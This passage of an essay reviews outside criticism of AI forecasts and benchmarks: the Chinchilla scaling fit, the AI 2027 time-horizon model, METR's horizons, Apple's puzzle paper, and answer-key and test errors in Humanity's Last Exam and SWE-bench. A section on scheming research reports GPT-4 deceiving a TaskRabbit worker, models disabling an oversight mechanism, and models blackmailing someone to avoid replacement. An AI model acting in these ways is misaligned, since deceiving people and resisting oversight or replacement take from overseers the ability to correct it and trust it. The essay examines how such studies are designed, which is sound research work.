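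The corrected fit gives a = 0.51, in line with the team's other two methods. For a model like Chinchilla, it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio the team actually used, whereas the faulty fit implied about 70. Finding the flaw therefore made the main conclusion more credible, and anyone who had rejected the law because of its confidence intervals would have committed what Hallquist calls the statistician's fallacy. The flaw mattered most to people who had used the faulty constants in other calculations. Besiroglu and colleagues list several of them, including some at Epoch.

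One step in the critique did depend on knowledge of the subject. The critics set aside five runs that used very little training text for the size of the model and had losses up to 70% higher than similar runs. Someone who has trained models can better judge whether such runs are accidents or a sign that the formula fails under those conditions. The critics sensibly showed that the original fit was poor with or without these runs.

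Then a blogger checked the critics. *Chinchilla Scaling* is also the start of the blog post's title, *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024). The blogger extracted the same dots and got model sizes that differed by about 10%. The graph's vertical axis is logarithmic, so the distance from 100 billion parameters down to 10 billion should be

log(100/10) / log(100/40) = 2.513

times the distance from 100 billion to 40 billion. In the critics' code the ratio was 2.483. The blogger concluded that they had misplaced the axis labels, and refitted the formula with corrected sizes, which changed it very little.

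This check assumes that a dashed line on the graph marks exactly 40 billion. When the blogger wrote to the critics, Besiroglu replied that the line was probably at 39.5 or 39.6 billion. The blogger then worked out 39.554 billion from a neighbouring graph. With that number the ratio should be 2.483, which is what the critics had. The post still lists the critics' label positions as wrong, but they seem to have been right.

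### Ten times the first doubling

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An appendix by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic modelled when AI might become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. That June a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. Titotal claimed no expertise in AI, promised to "stay in my lane", and had Lifland check a draft for factual errors.

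The simpler of the two methods in the appendix extrapolates *time horizons*, which the research organisation METR measures. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time. It is not how long the AI can work alone, as METR (2026) has had to point out. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of about 4.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a chance of 40 to 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take

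4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the calculation, so an AI that began at 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day as one that began at 15 minutes. The first AI would take 44 months to reach 15 minutes and about one more month to reach infinity.

This objection is content-neutral and correct. But the simulation stopped before the curve reached infinity, once the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder, which Jurkovic put at 1.5 months of human work and Lifland at 10 years. To test how much the infinity matters, one can substitute a curve that speeds up without ever becoming infinite. Suppose successive doublings take 9/9, 9/10, 9/11, 9/12 and so on of the first doubling time. The second doubling is still 10% shorter than the first, but the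 sum of these fractions grows without limit, so the horizon remains finite at every date.

| Doubling times | To 1.5 months of work | To 10 years of work | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
| 9/9, 9/10, 9/11 … of the first | 31 months | 43 months | Never |
| Each 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |

(These figures count a month of work as 167 hours and leave out the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up AI research.) Removing the infinity delays the superhuman coder by two to six months, while removing the speed-up delays it by 16 to 36 months. So titotal's most striking objection has a fairly small effect on the date, and the most important question is whether doublings get faster.

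An infinite time horizon isn't obviously absurd, since an AI that can finish a task of any length has one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes growth that is merely faster than exponential from growth that reaches infinity, and notes that time horizons can become infinite without other measures of intelligence doing so. A critic therefore has to know what a time horizon measures to object to the infinity itself.

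The missing starting value is a more serious fault. In the model, the speed of a doubling depends on how many doublings have happened since the simulation began, not on how long the tasks are. If the true starting horizon were 7.5 minutes, the AI would need one more doubling, which by the 10% rule would delay Jurkovic's date by only about a month and a half. When a Reddit user entered a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds into the actual code, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

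Titotal also complained that the model used a fixed 10% while it drew most other parameters at random. Reaching Lifland's threshold takes 37 months with 10%, 51 with 5%, and 28 with 15%. The AI Futures Project had itself circulated a graph labelled 15%.

### What Lifland conceded

One of several reasons Lifland and Jurkovic gave for expecting faster doublings was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. Titotal showed that this is a reason to expect slower doublings. Suppose a company finishes one model in January 2023 and releases it seven months later, then finishes a better one in January 2025 and releases it after one month. The releases are 18 months apart, but the models are 24 months apart, so a graph of release dates makes progress look faster than it was. A reader can see this without knowing how a language model works. Lifland dropped the argument after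 Titotal's criticism.

Another reason was that long tasks may differ less from one another than short ones do. Someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year one. Titotal doubted that this holds for AI, because AI systems have many more tutorials to learn from for short tasks. This objection is a claim about how AI systems learn. Neither side had measurements, and titotal admitted to having no experience of AI research laboratories.

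In reply, Lifland thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes, and agreed that the circulated graph did not represent the model. He accepted that the write-up should have made clear that even the "exponential" version sped up, because it too assumed that AI would accelerate research. For a second method, the appendix described fitting a curve to scores on a test called RE-Bench, but the simulation used the forecasters' own guesses instead. Lifland also agreed to make that clear.

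He had meanwhile updated the model. The new version let the 10% vary and allowed the speed-up to begin at different task lengths, which partly fixes the problem with the starting value. His median dates moved to 2029 and 2030, but he still gave a 25 to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He first wrote that the critique did not significantly move the overall median, but later added that changes made because of it plausibly would.

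Lifland still thought the model should include effects with little data behind them, since leaving them out would also be a guess. He called the model the "least bad" one available. Being the least bad is a reason to use the model if one needs a date, but it doesn't show how far off that date may be.

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model understated its uncertainty and that it broke when the starting horizon was set to nanoseconds. But he thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics, when people have to make decisions about AI whether or not a good model exists. He also argued that nobody believes the horizon is 15 nanoseconds, and that if progress really does run away, it is acceptable for the formula to produce nonsense afterwards.

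Mowshowitz is right that a model needs to work only in the range where people use it, but the fault also affects sensible starting values such as 7.5 minutes, though less visibly. He would have delayed the speed-up until the horizon was at least some minutes long, which seems a better answer than his defence of the original. He also said that the accelerating curve needn't fit the past because it describes something mostly in the future. He may be right, but then the past can't be evidence for the curve.

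### Four curves through the same points

*METR Time Horizons* reports that the time horizon doubled about every 3.5 months for recent models, compared with 7 months in METR's original estimate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds an acceleration, around the time companies began training models to reason at length, though one of its four metrics shows none. So far, a single change to a faster but steady rate would produce much the same data as doubling times that keep getting shorter.

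*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post from early 2026, examined this with a method from educational testing that estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together. The post fitted four curves, which matched the data about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length.

| Curve | One month of work | 125 years of work |
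|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) likewise fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and finds a plateau plausible. METR replied to the forum post that some of the curves would probably fit badly if the data went back to 2019. The author added the older data, and the four curves still fitted about equally well, so this part of the criticism, which is close to content-neutral, held up.

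The post's other main claim was that METR had overstated 80% horizons roughly tenfold. The author thought METR had calculated the horizon for tasks of average difficulty, but tasks that take people equally long can differ a lot in difficulty for an AI. Suppose an AI succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks of average difficulty, 99% of the time on easy ones and 14% of the time on hard ones, which are as far above average difficulty as the easy ones are below it. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, it will succeed on only 56% of them.

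METR answered that it fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, including the hard ones, so the result already reflects most of this variation. The author conceded misdescribing the method but still doubted that METR's curve reflected the whole spread. For one recent model, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, while the author estimated 5 minutes.

Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected the difference came from the task lengths. METR had timed people on some tasks, but for others a researcher had estimated the time. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had a time from someone who finished. The forum author had treated measured and estimated times alike. Errors in the estimates make tasks of the same length seem to differ more than they do, which lowers the 80% horizon. The data file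 marks which times are estimates, but Barry admits the label isn't very clear, so a critic who took the file as it stood could easily miss this.

Barry then looked for weaknesses in METR's own calculations. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that METR had corrected a mistake that made its fitted curves too flat, and that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It also describes an odd result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If the model had done better than it did and passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

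A score that falls when performance improves is flawed whatever it measures. But at the forum author's estimate of one doubling every 4.3 months, the gap between 9 and 12 hours represents less than two months of progress. Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. METR also reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. At least within METR's software tasks, the time a person needs for a task predicts its difficulty for an AI well, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Deciding which tasks a forecast should be about requires knowing what AI researchers' daily work involves.

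### The forecasts since then

The AI Futures Project later replaced the model that titotal had criticised, but the new model also needed an estimate of how much easier each doubling gets. In January 2026 METR warned that there was little data on this number, and that changing it could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

Forecasts first moved later, then earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group had added other evidence to METR's time horizons, and its dates were slightly earlier again. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

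There is also some evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR considered this report in the organization's *Notes* in July 2026 and argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone plausibly make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive.

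Doublings and coding have both become faster, so an early date for superhuman coders looks more likely than it did when titotal wrote. Titotal declined to offer a forecast and showed only that this model gave little support for one, so readers who took the critique as a reason to expect a late date went further than it did. But the new evidence doesn't fix the old curve, which lets the speed of a doubling depend on when the simulation starts. That will still be a mistake even if superhuman coders arrive in 2027.

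The new evidence is more directly relevant to a remark near the end of the critique, where titotal expressed confidence that a "software-only singularity" would not work. In this scenario, AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. titotal gives no argument against it, and the arithmetic of doublings doesn't provide one. Kwa's estimate for one company is some evidence for the idea, but we can't tell how strong without knowing how much a shortage of computing power holds back research there.

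## Outside criticism of evaluations of AI models

METR's time horizons, like most measures of AI progress, come from evaluations, in which models attempt a set of tasks and a program or a person grades the results. Researchers call an evaluation a benchmark when many laboratories use the same tasks.

### Six pairs and a boat for three

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The team, at Apple, gave them four kinds of puzzle and made each kind steadily larger. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. The models also wrote less reasoning as they neared that point, although they had plenty of room left. The team concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".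 Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" in BLOG@CACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*

In one of the puzzles, actors and their agents have to cross a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. In the paper, the boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more.

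Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that some of these puzzles have no solution. Lawsen credits most of the writing to an AI model, Claude Opus. *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (2025), a social media thread, calls Lawsen a "non-researcher" and quotes Lawsen's later admission that the reply was meant as obvious satire. But the mistake was real, and Lawsen, not Claude, had noticed it.

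Lawsen cites a published result, but a short argument is enough. Whenever the boat has landed and there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. A boat with three seats can carry only one pair between two such positions. If one pair crosses and one pair returns, each bank has as many pairs as before.

Now take the last crossing that starts with all the agents on the near bank. It moves at most three agents, so afterwards there are at most three pairs on the far bank. One pair has to bring the boat back, which leaves two. From then on, the far bank never has more than two pairs when the boat is on the near side. To finish, all the agents still on the near bank must cross together, so there can be at most three of them. The puzzle therefore has a solution only for

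2 + 3 = 5 pairs

or fewer. A fourth seat removes the limit, because two pairs can then go over for each pair that comes back.

This criticism is content-neutral, since the proof works for any six pairs of things under the same rules. But it applies only if the boat had three seats. A commenter on another critique pointed out that the printed prompt gives the boat's capacity only as "k" people, so the team might have used a bigger boat for the bigger puzzles. The appendix even seemed to limit the three-seat boat to puzzles with up to five pairs.

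According to the main text, the team used three seats for all the larger puzzles, which counts against this reading. In a later version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, explaining that a boat for four would change the structure of the problem and make it less suitable for testing planning. If they had used a boat for four all along, they could have refuted the criticism by saying so. They very likely used three seats, though they never quite admit that the puzzles were impossible.

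Leaving out every impossible puzzle hardly changes the finding of Shojaee and colleagues for the models they tested because, as they point out, most of the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution. Lawsen also wrote that models got zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but gave no examples of a model doing so. A model that listed illegal moves would have scored zero too. The conference version of *The Illusion of Thinking* says that the team filtered out answers that didn't follow the requested format, so a model that wrote only "this is impossible" may not have been scored at all.

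### How much room the models had

Lawsen's other main charge concerned the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving the puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. The first version of the reply said these lists "systematically exceed" the length of answer a model can produce, but the revised version says they "risk exceeding" it.

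The wording changed because the first calculation had made a wrong assumption about how models write. The prompt told the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution, and Lawsen's first version assumed that they would write out the whole list again after each move. The total length would then be about 5 × (2ⁿ)² tokens. For seven disks that is 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000, so the calculation seemed to explain why models failed at about that size. But commenters who had seen the models' output said that they go straight to the final list, which takes about 10 tokens a move. (Many readers blamed Claude for the mistake. Lawsen says that a human reader of the draft had suggested it.)

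| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list if 99.7% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 91% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 68% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 46% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost none |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost none |

The list fits within the limit for up to 12 disks, but most models were failing by eight or nine disks, where the list takes up less than a tenth of the limit. The original paper had tested even larger towers, and the team later removed those with more than 12 disks. So the charge was correct for the largest towers but wrong for the smaller ones on which most models were already failing.

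Lawsen then argued that the models were choosing to stop early. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* gives some evidence for this. In a rerun of the task with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that a full solution needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed moves that it had not worked out and that were wrong. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first illegal move comes early, after about 40 of the 255 moves for eight disks. That refutes the idea that the models ran out of space, but a model that had given up and was listing moves carelessly would also make an early mistake. Telling carelessness from confusion requires reading what the models wrote and knowing how they usually behave on tedious tasks.

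Readers don't need such knowledge to understand the last column of the table. Because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, a model that got one move in 333 wrong, whatever the size of the tower, would go from usually succeeding to almost always failing within a few disks. A sharp fall in perfect answers therefore doesn't by itself show that anything has broken down. However, the actual errors don't fit a constant error rate very well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, so its error rate must have risen with the size of the tower.

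Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did this with "very high accuracy", though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. Shojaee and colleagues had given models the algorithm and found that they still failed at about the same puzzle size. The two results are compatible, because the models had the method but couldn't, or wouldn't, carry it out step by step for hundreds of moves. Whether this counts as a failure of reasoning depends on what the puzzle is meant to measure, which is a question of construct validity.

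### The replication

In July 2025 Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only river crossings that have a solution, and the model solved them with up to 100 pairs. (The abstract says "over 100", but 100 was the most they tried.)

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the boat in the 100-pair puzzle had four seats and the model only had to repeat "two pairs over, one pair back" for 197 crossings. The model did worst with five pairs and three seats, which is the largest puzzle that a boat for three allows and leaves very little freedom at each step. A puzzle with 100 pairs can be far easier than one with five, which undermines the original paper's use of the number of pairs as a measure of difficulty. The replication also contains a slip. Its discussion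 describes puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as having a "broader solution space", but under the replication's own rule they have no solutions.

For the Tower of Hanoi, the team asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position reached. Each answer was short, so length should not have been a constraint, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse. They began to struggle at four disks, often moving the same disks back and forth endlessly. These results are evidence against Lawsen's explanation, at least as a complete one. However, the team tested only one model, with ten attempts at each size, and continuing from a partly solved position is a somewhat different task from writing out a familiar procedure.

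The critics' objection to the River Crossing test was correct, and it required no knowledge of AI. Their objection to the Tower of Hanoi test was mostly wrong.

Models have since improved a lot. Todd reported that by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Models now also commonly work as agents that can run programs, and a few lines of code can print the moves for any number of disks. A model that can prove a theorem might still make a mistake when typing out 1,023 moves. But a fundamental barrier to generalizable reasoning should have prevented the proofs too, so the 2025 paper's broad conclusion now looks wrong, whatever made the models fail at eight disks. The impossible puzzles, which people seized on to dismiss that conclusion, have very little to do with why it looks wrong.

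### Wrong answers in the answer key

Checking the answer to a chemistry exam question requires knowledge of chemistry, whereas checking a river crossing requires only patience. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions that specialists wrote in dozens of subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents to search the scientific literature, noticed errors while testing its agents on the chemistry and biology questions. It then audited those questions using AI analysis and human experts. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% of the official answers were incorrect or misleading when judged against published research. The benchmark's original expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers in full. FutureHouse also released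 a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

The organisers revised their paper in response and, after their own check, estimated the error rate at 18%. That is well below FutureHouse's 29%, but still nearly one question in five. If every entry counted as an error in the answer key is simply wrong, a model that always answered correctly would score at most 82% by the organisers' estimate and 71% by FutureHouse's.

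An outsider could have predicted the problem, though not found the bad questions. The organisers wanted a hard exam, so they kept only questions that leading models got wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong official answer. If the models can answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, only 190 of those survive. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones survive, because a model that gives the true answer appears to have failed. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to

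50 / (190 + 50) = 21%.

The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to the journal that published every surprising paper and only some of the others, and to any exam whose organisers choose questions by whether a good student gets them "wrong".

An outsider can narrow the search for errors in an answer key by looking for questions where several strong models agree with one another but not with the key. The key may still be right, since models learn from much the same text and may share a misconception. Somebody still has to look up the facts, which can be obscure. In one exchange about the audit, an argument relied on the claim that snakeflies, a kind of insect, had never been found in New Zealand. But an encyclopedia of insects says that they were introduced there about a century ago and did not become established. An entomologist could judge much better than a statistician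 whether that makes an answer wrong.

### Chimpanzees and scheming

A test with a corrected answer key may still not measure what its authors say it does. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) raise this concern about research on scheming, which they define as AI systems "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". All twelve worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, so they were not outsiders to AI. But they drew their argument from the history of another field, the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language.

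The best-known ape was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and her trainers thought she had invented the phrase. Perhaps she had, but nobody had worked out how often such a combination would turn up by chance. A few striking phrases are much less impressive if they come from thousands of meaningless ones.

The psychologist Herb Terrace initially believed that apes could learn language. He recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and saw on the videos that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim asked for an orange using only five different signs, in no particular order. Terrace suggested that the apes had merely learned to keep signing until they got a treat. After he published, funding for such projects disappeared.

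Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in work on scheming. In one story, OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing because the model couldn't. In another study, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and then gave them a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. A model that disables it may be following that instruction rather than scheming.

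A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies welcomed the critique and agreed with much of it, including the need for control conditions. The researcher argued, however, that the importance of controls depends on the claim being tested. A study without them provides almost no information about how likely a model is to misbehave, because researchers can make a model do nearly anything by instructing it to. But a single failure, even in a contrived situation, is enough to disprove a claim that the model always follows its rules.

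A single case disproves the claim that a model never does something, but it is very weak evidence of how often the model does it. This distinction seems right, and people can apply it without knowing anything about AI. Suppose a model blackmails someone in 40 of 100 runs when an email threatens to replace it, and in 38 of 100 runs without that email. The runs prove that the model can produce blackmail, but they give hardly any reason to think it was trying to save itself. Anyone can ask for the rate without the threat, but choosing a fair comparison scenario is harder, because small changes in wording can affect a model in ways that only people who work with models are likely to expect.

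The two sides disagree more sharply about words such as "wants" and "understands". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. The reply is that if a model plays characters, it makes sense to speak of what a character wants, and the character that matters most is the helpful assistant that people meet by default. This is a good answer as long as the model keeps playing the assistant. Neither comparison shows whether a scenario set in a fictional company full of incriminating emails still tests the assistant or brings out some other character, because that depends on how training shapes a model.

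The analogy with ape research also has limits. The reply mentions that the early work with apes may have been closer to the truth than its reputation suggests, and most AI researchers are in no position to judge. Even if the reputation is deserved, one field's failure doesn't show that another has failed. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues themselves describe, on models that deliberately give wrong answers, the researchers did compare their instructions with control instructions. The history of Washoe and Nim can help critics know what to look for, but they still have to examine each study.

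### Tests that reject correct solutions

Running a model's code against tests doesn't always show whether the code is correct. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real programming projects. A model reads a description of a fault or a missing feature and changes the code, and then tests that it hasn't seen check the result. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

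The obvious check, running the tests on the project's own repair, would not have found this second fault, because the programmers wrote the tests to pass with that repair. Showing that a test is too strict requires a different solution that meets every requirement in the description but still fails the test.

Suppose a task description specifies a function that reads dates, and the test calls this function "parse_day", a name that isn't in the description. A model that writes a correct function called "read_date" will fail the test. Someone who can barely program could find cases like this by searching for names that occur in the test but not in the description. Some of these would be false alarms, because the surrounding code may make the name obvious, and a programmer would have to identify those. If the test accepts only one treatment of an unusual date, only someone who knows what the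 project's users expect can judge whether another treatment is also correct.

Outsiders can often catch the opposite fault, a test that is too easy to pass, more easily. A 2025 audit of several benchmarks found that SWE-bench Verified had too few test cases, so wrong solutions could pass, and that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. Anyone can discover the flaw in τ-bench by submitting empty responses and checking the score.

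Scores alone would only have hinted that SWE-bench Verified was rejecting correct solutions, because when every leading model fails the same problem, either the problem is very hard or the test is broken. Passing a badly written test can be more revealing than failing it, since it can show that a model has learned the answers. If a test requires a function to be called "parse_day" and nothing in the description or the code suggests that name, a model that uses it has probably seen the original fix.

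The problems and their tests were public, so any competent programmer could have found the first bad test years earlier. Counting the bad tests takes a team of programmers and a lot of time. It makes sense to start with problems that models keep failing, but bad tests will be more common there than in the benchmark as a whole, so a critic who applied the audit's error rate to all 500 problems would overstate how many have bad tests.
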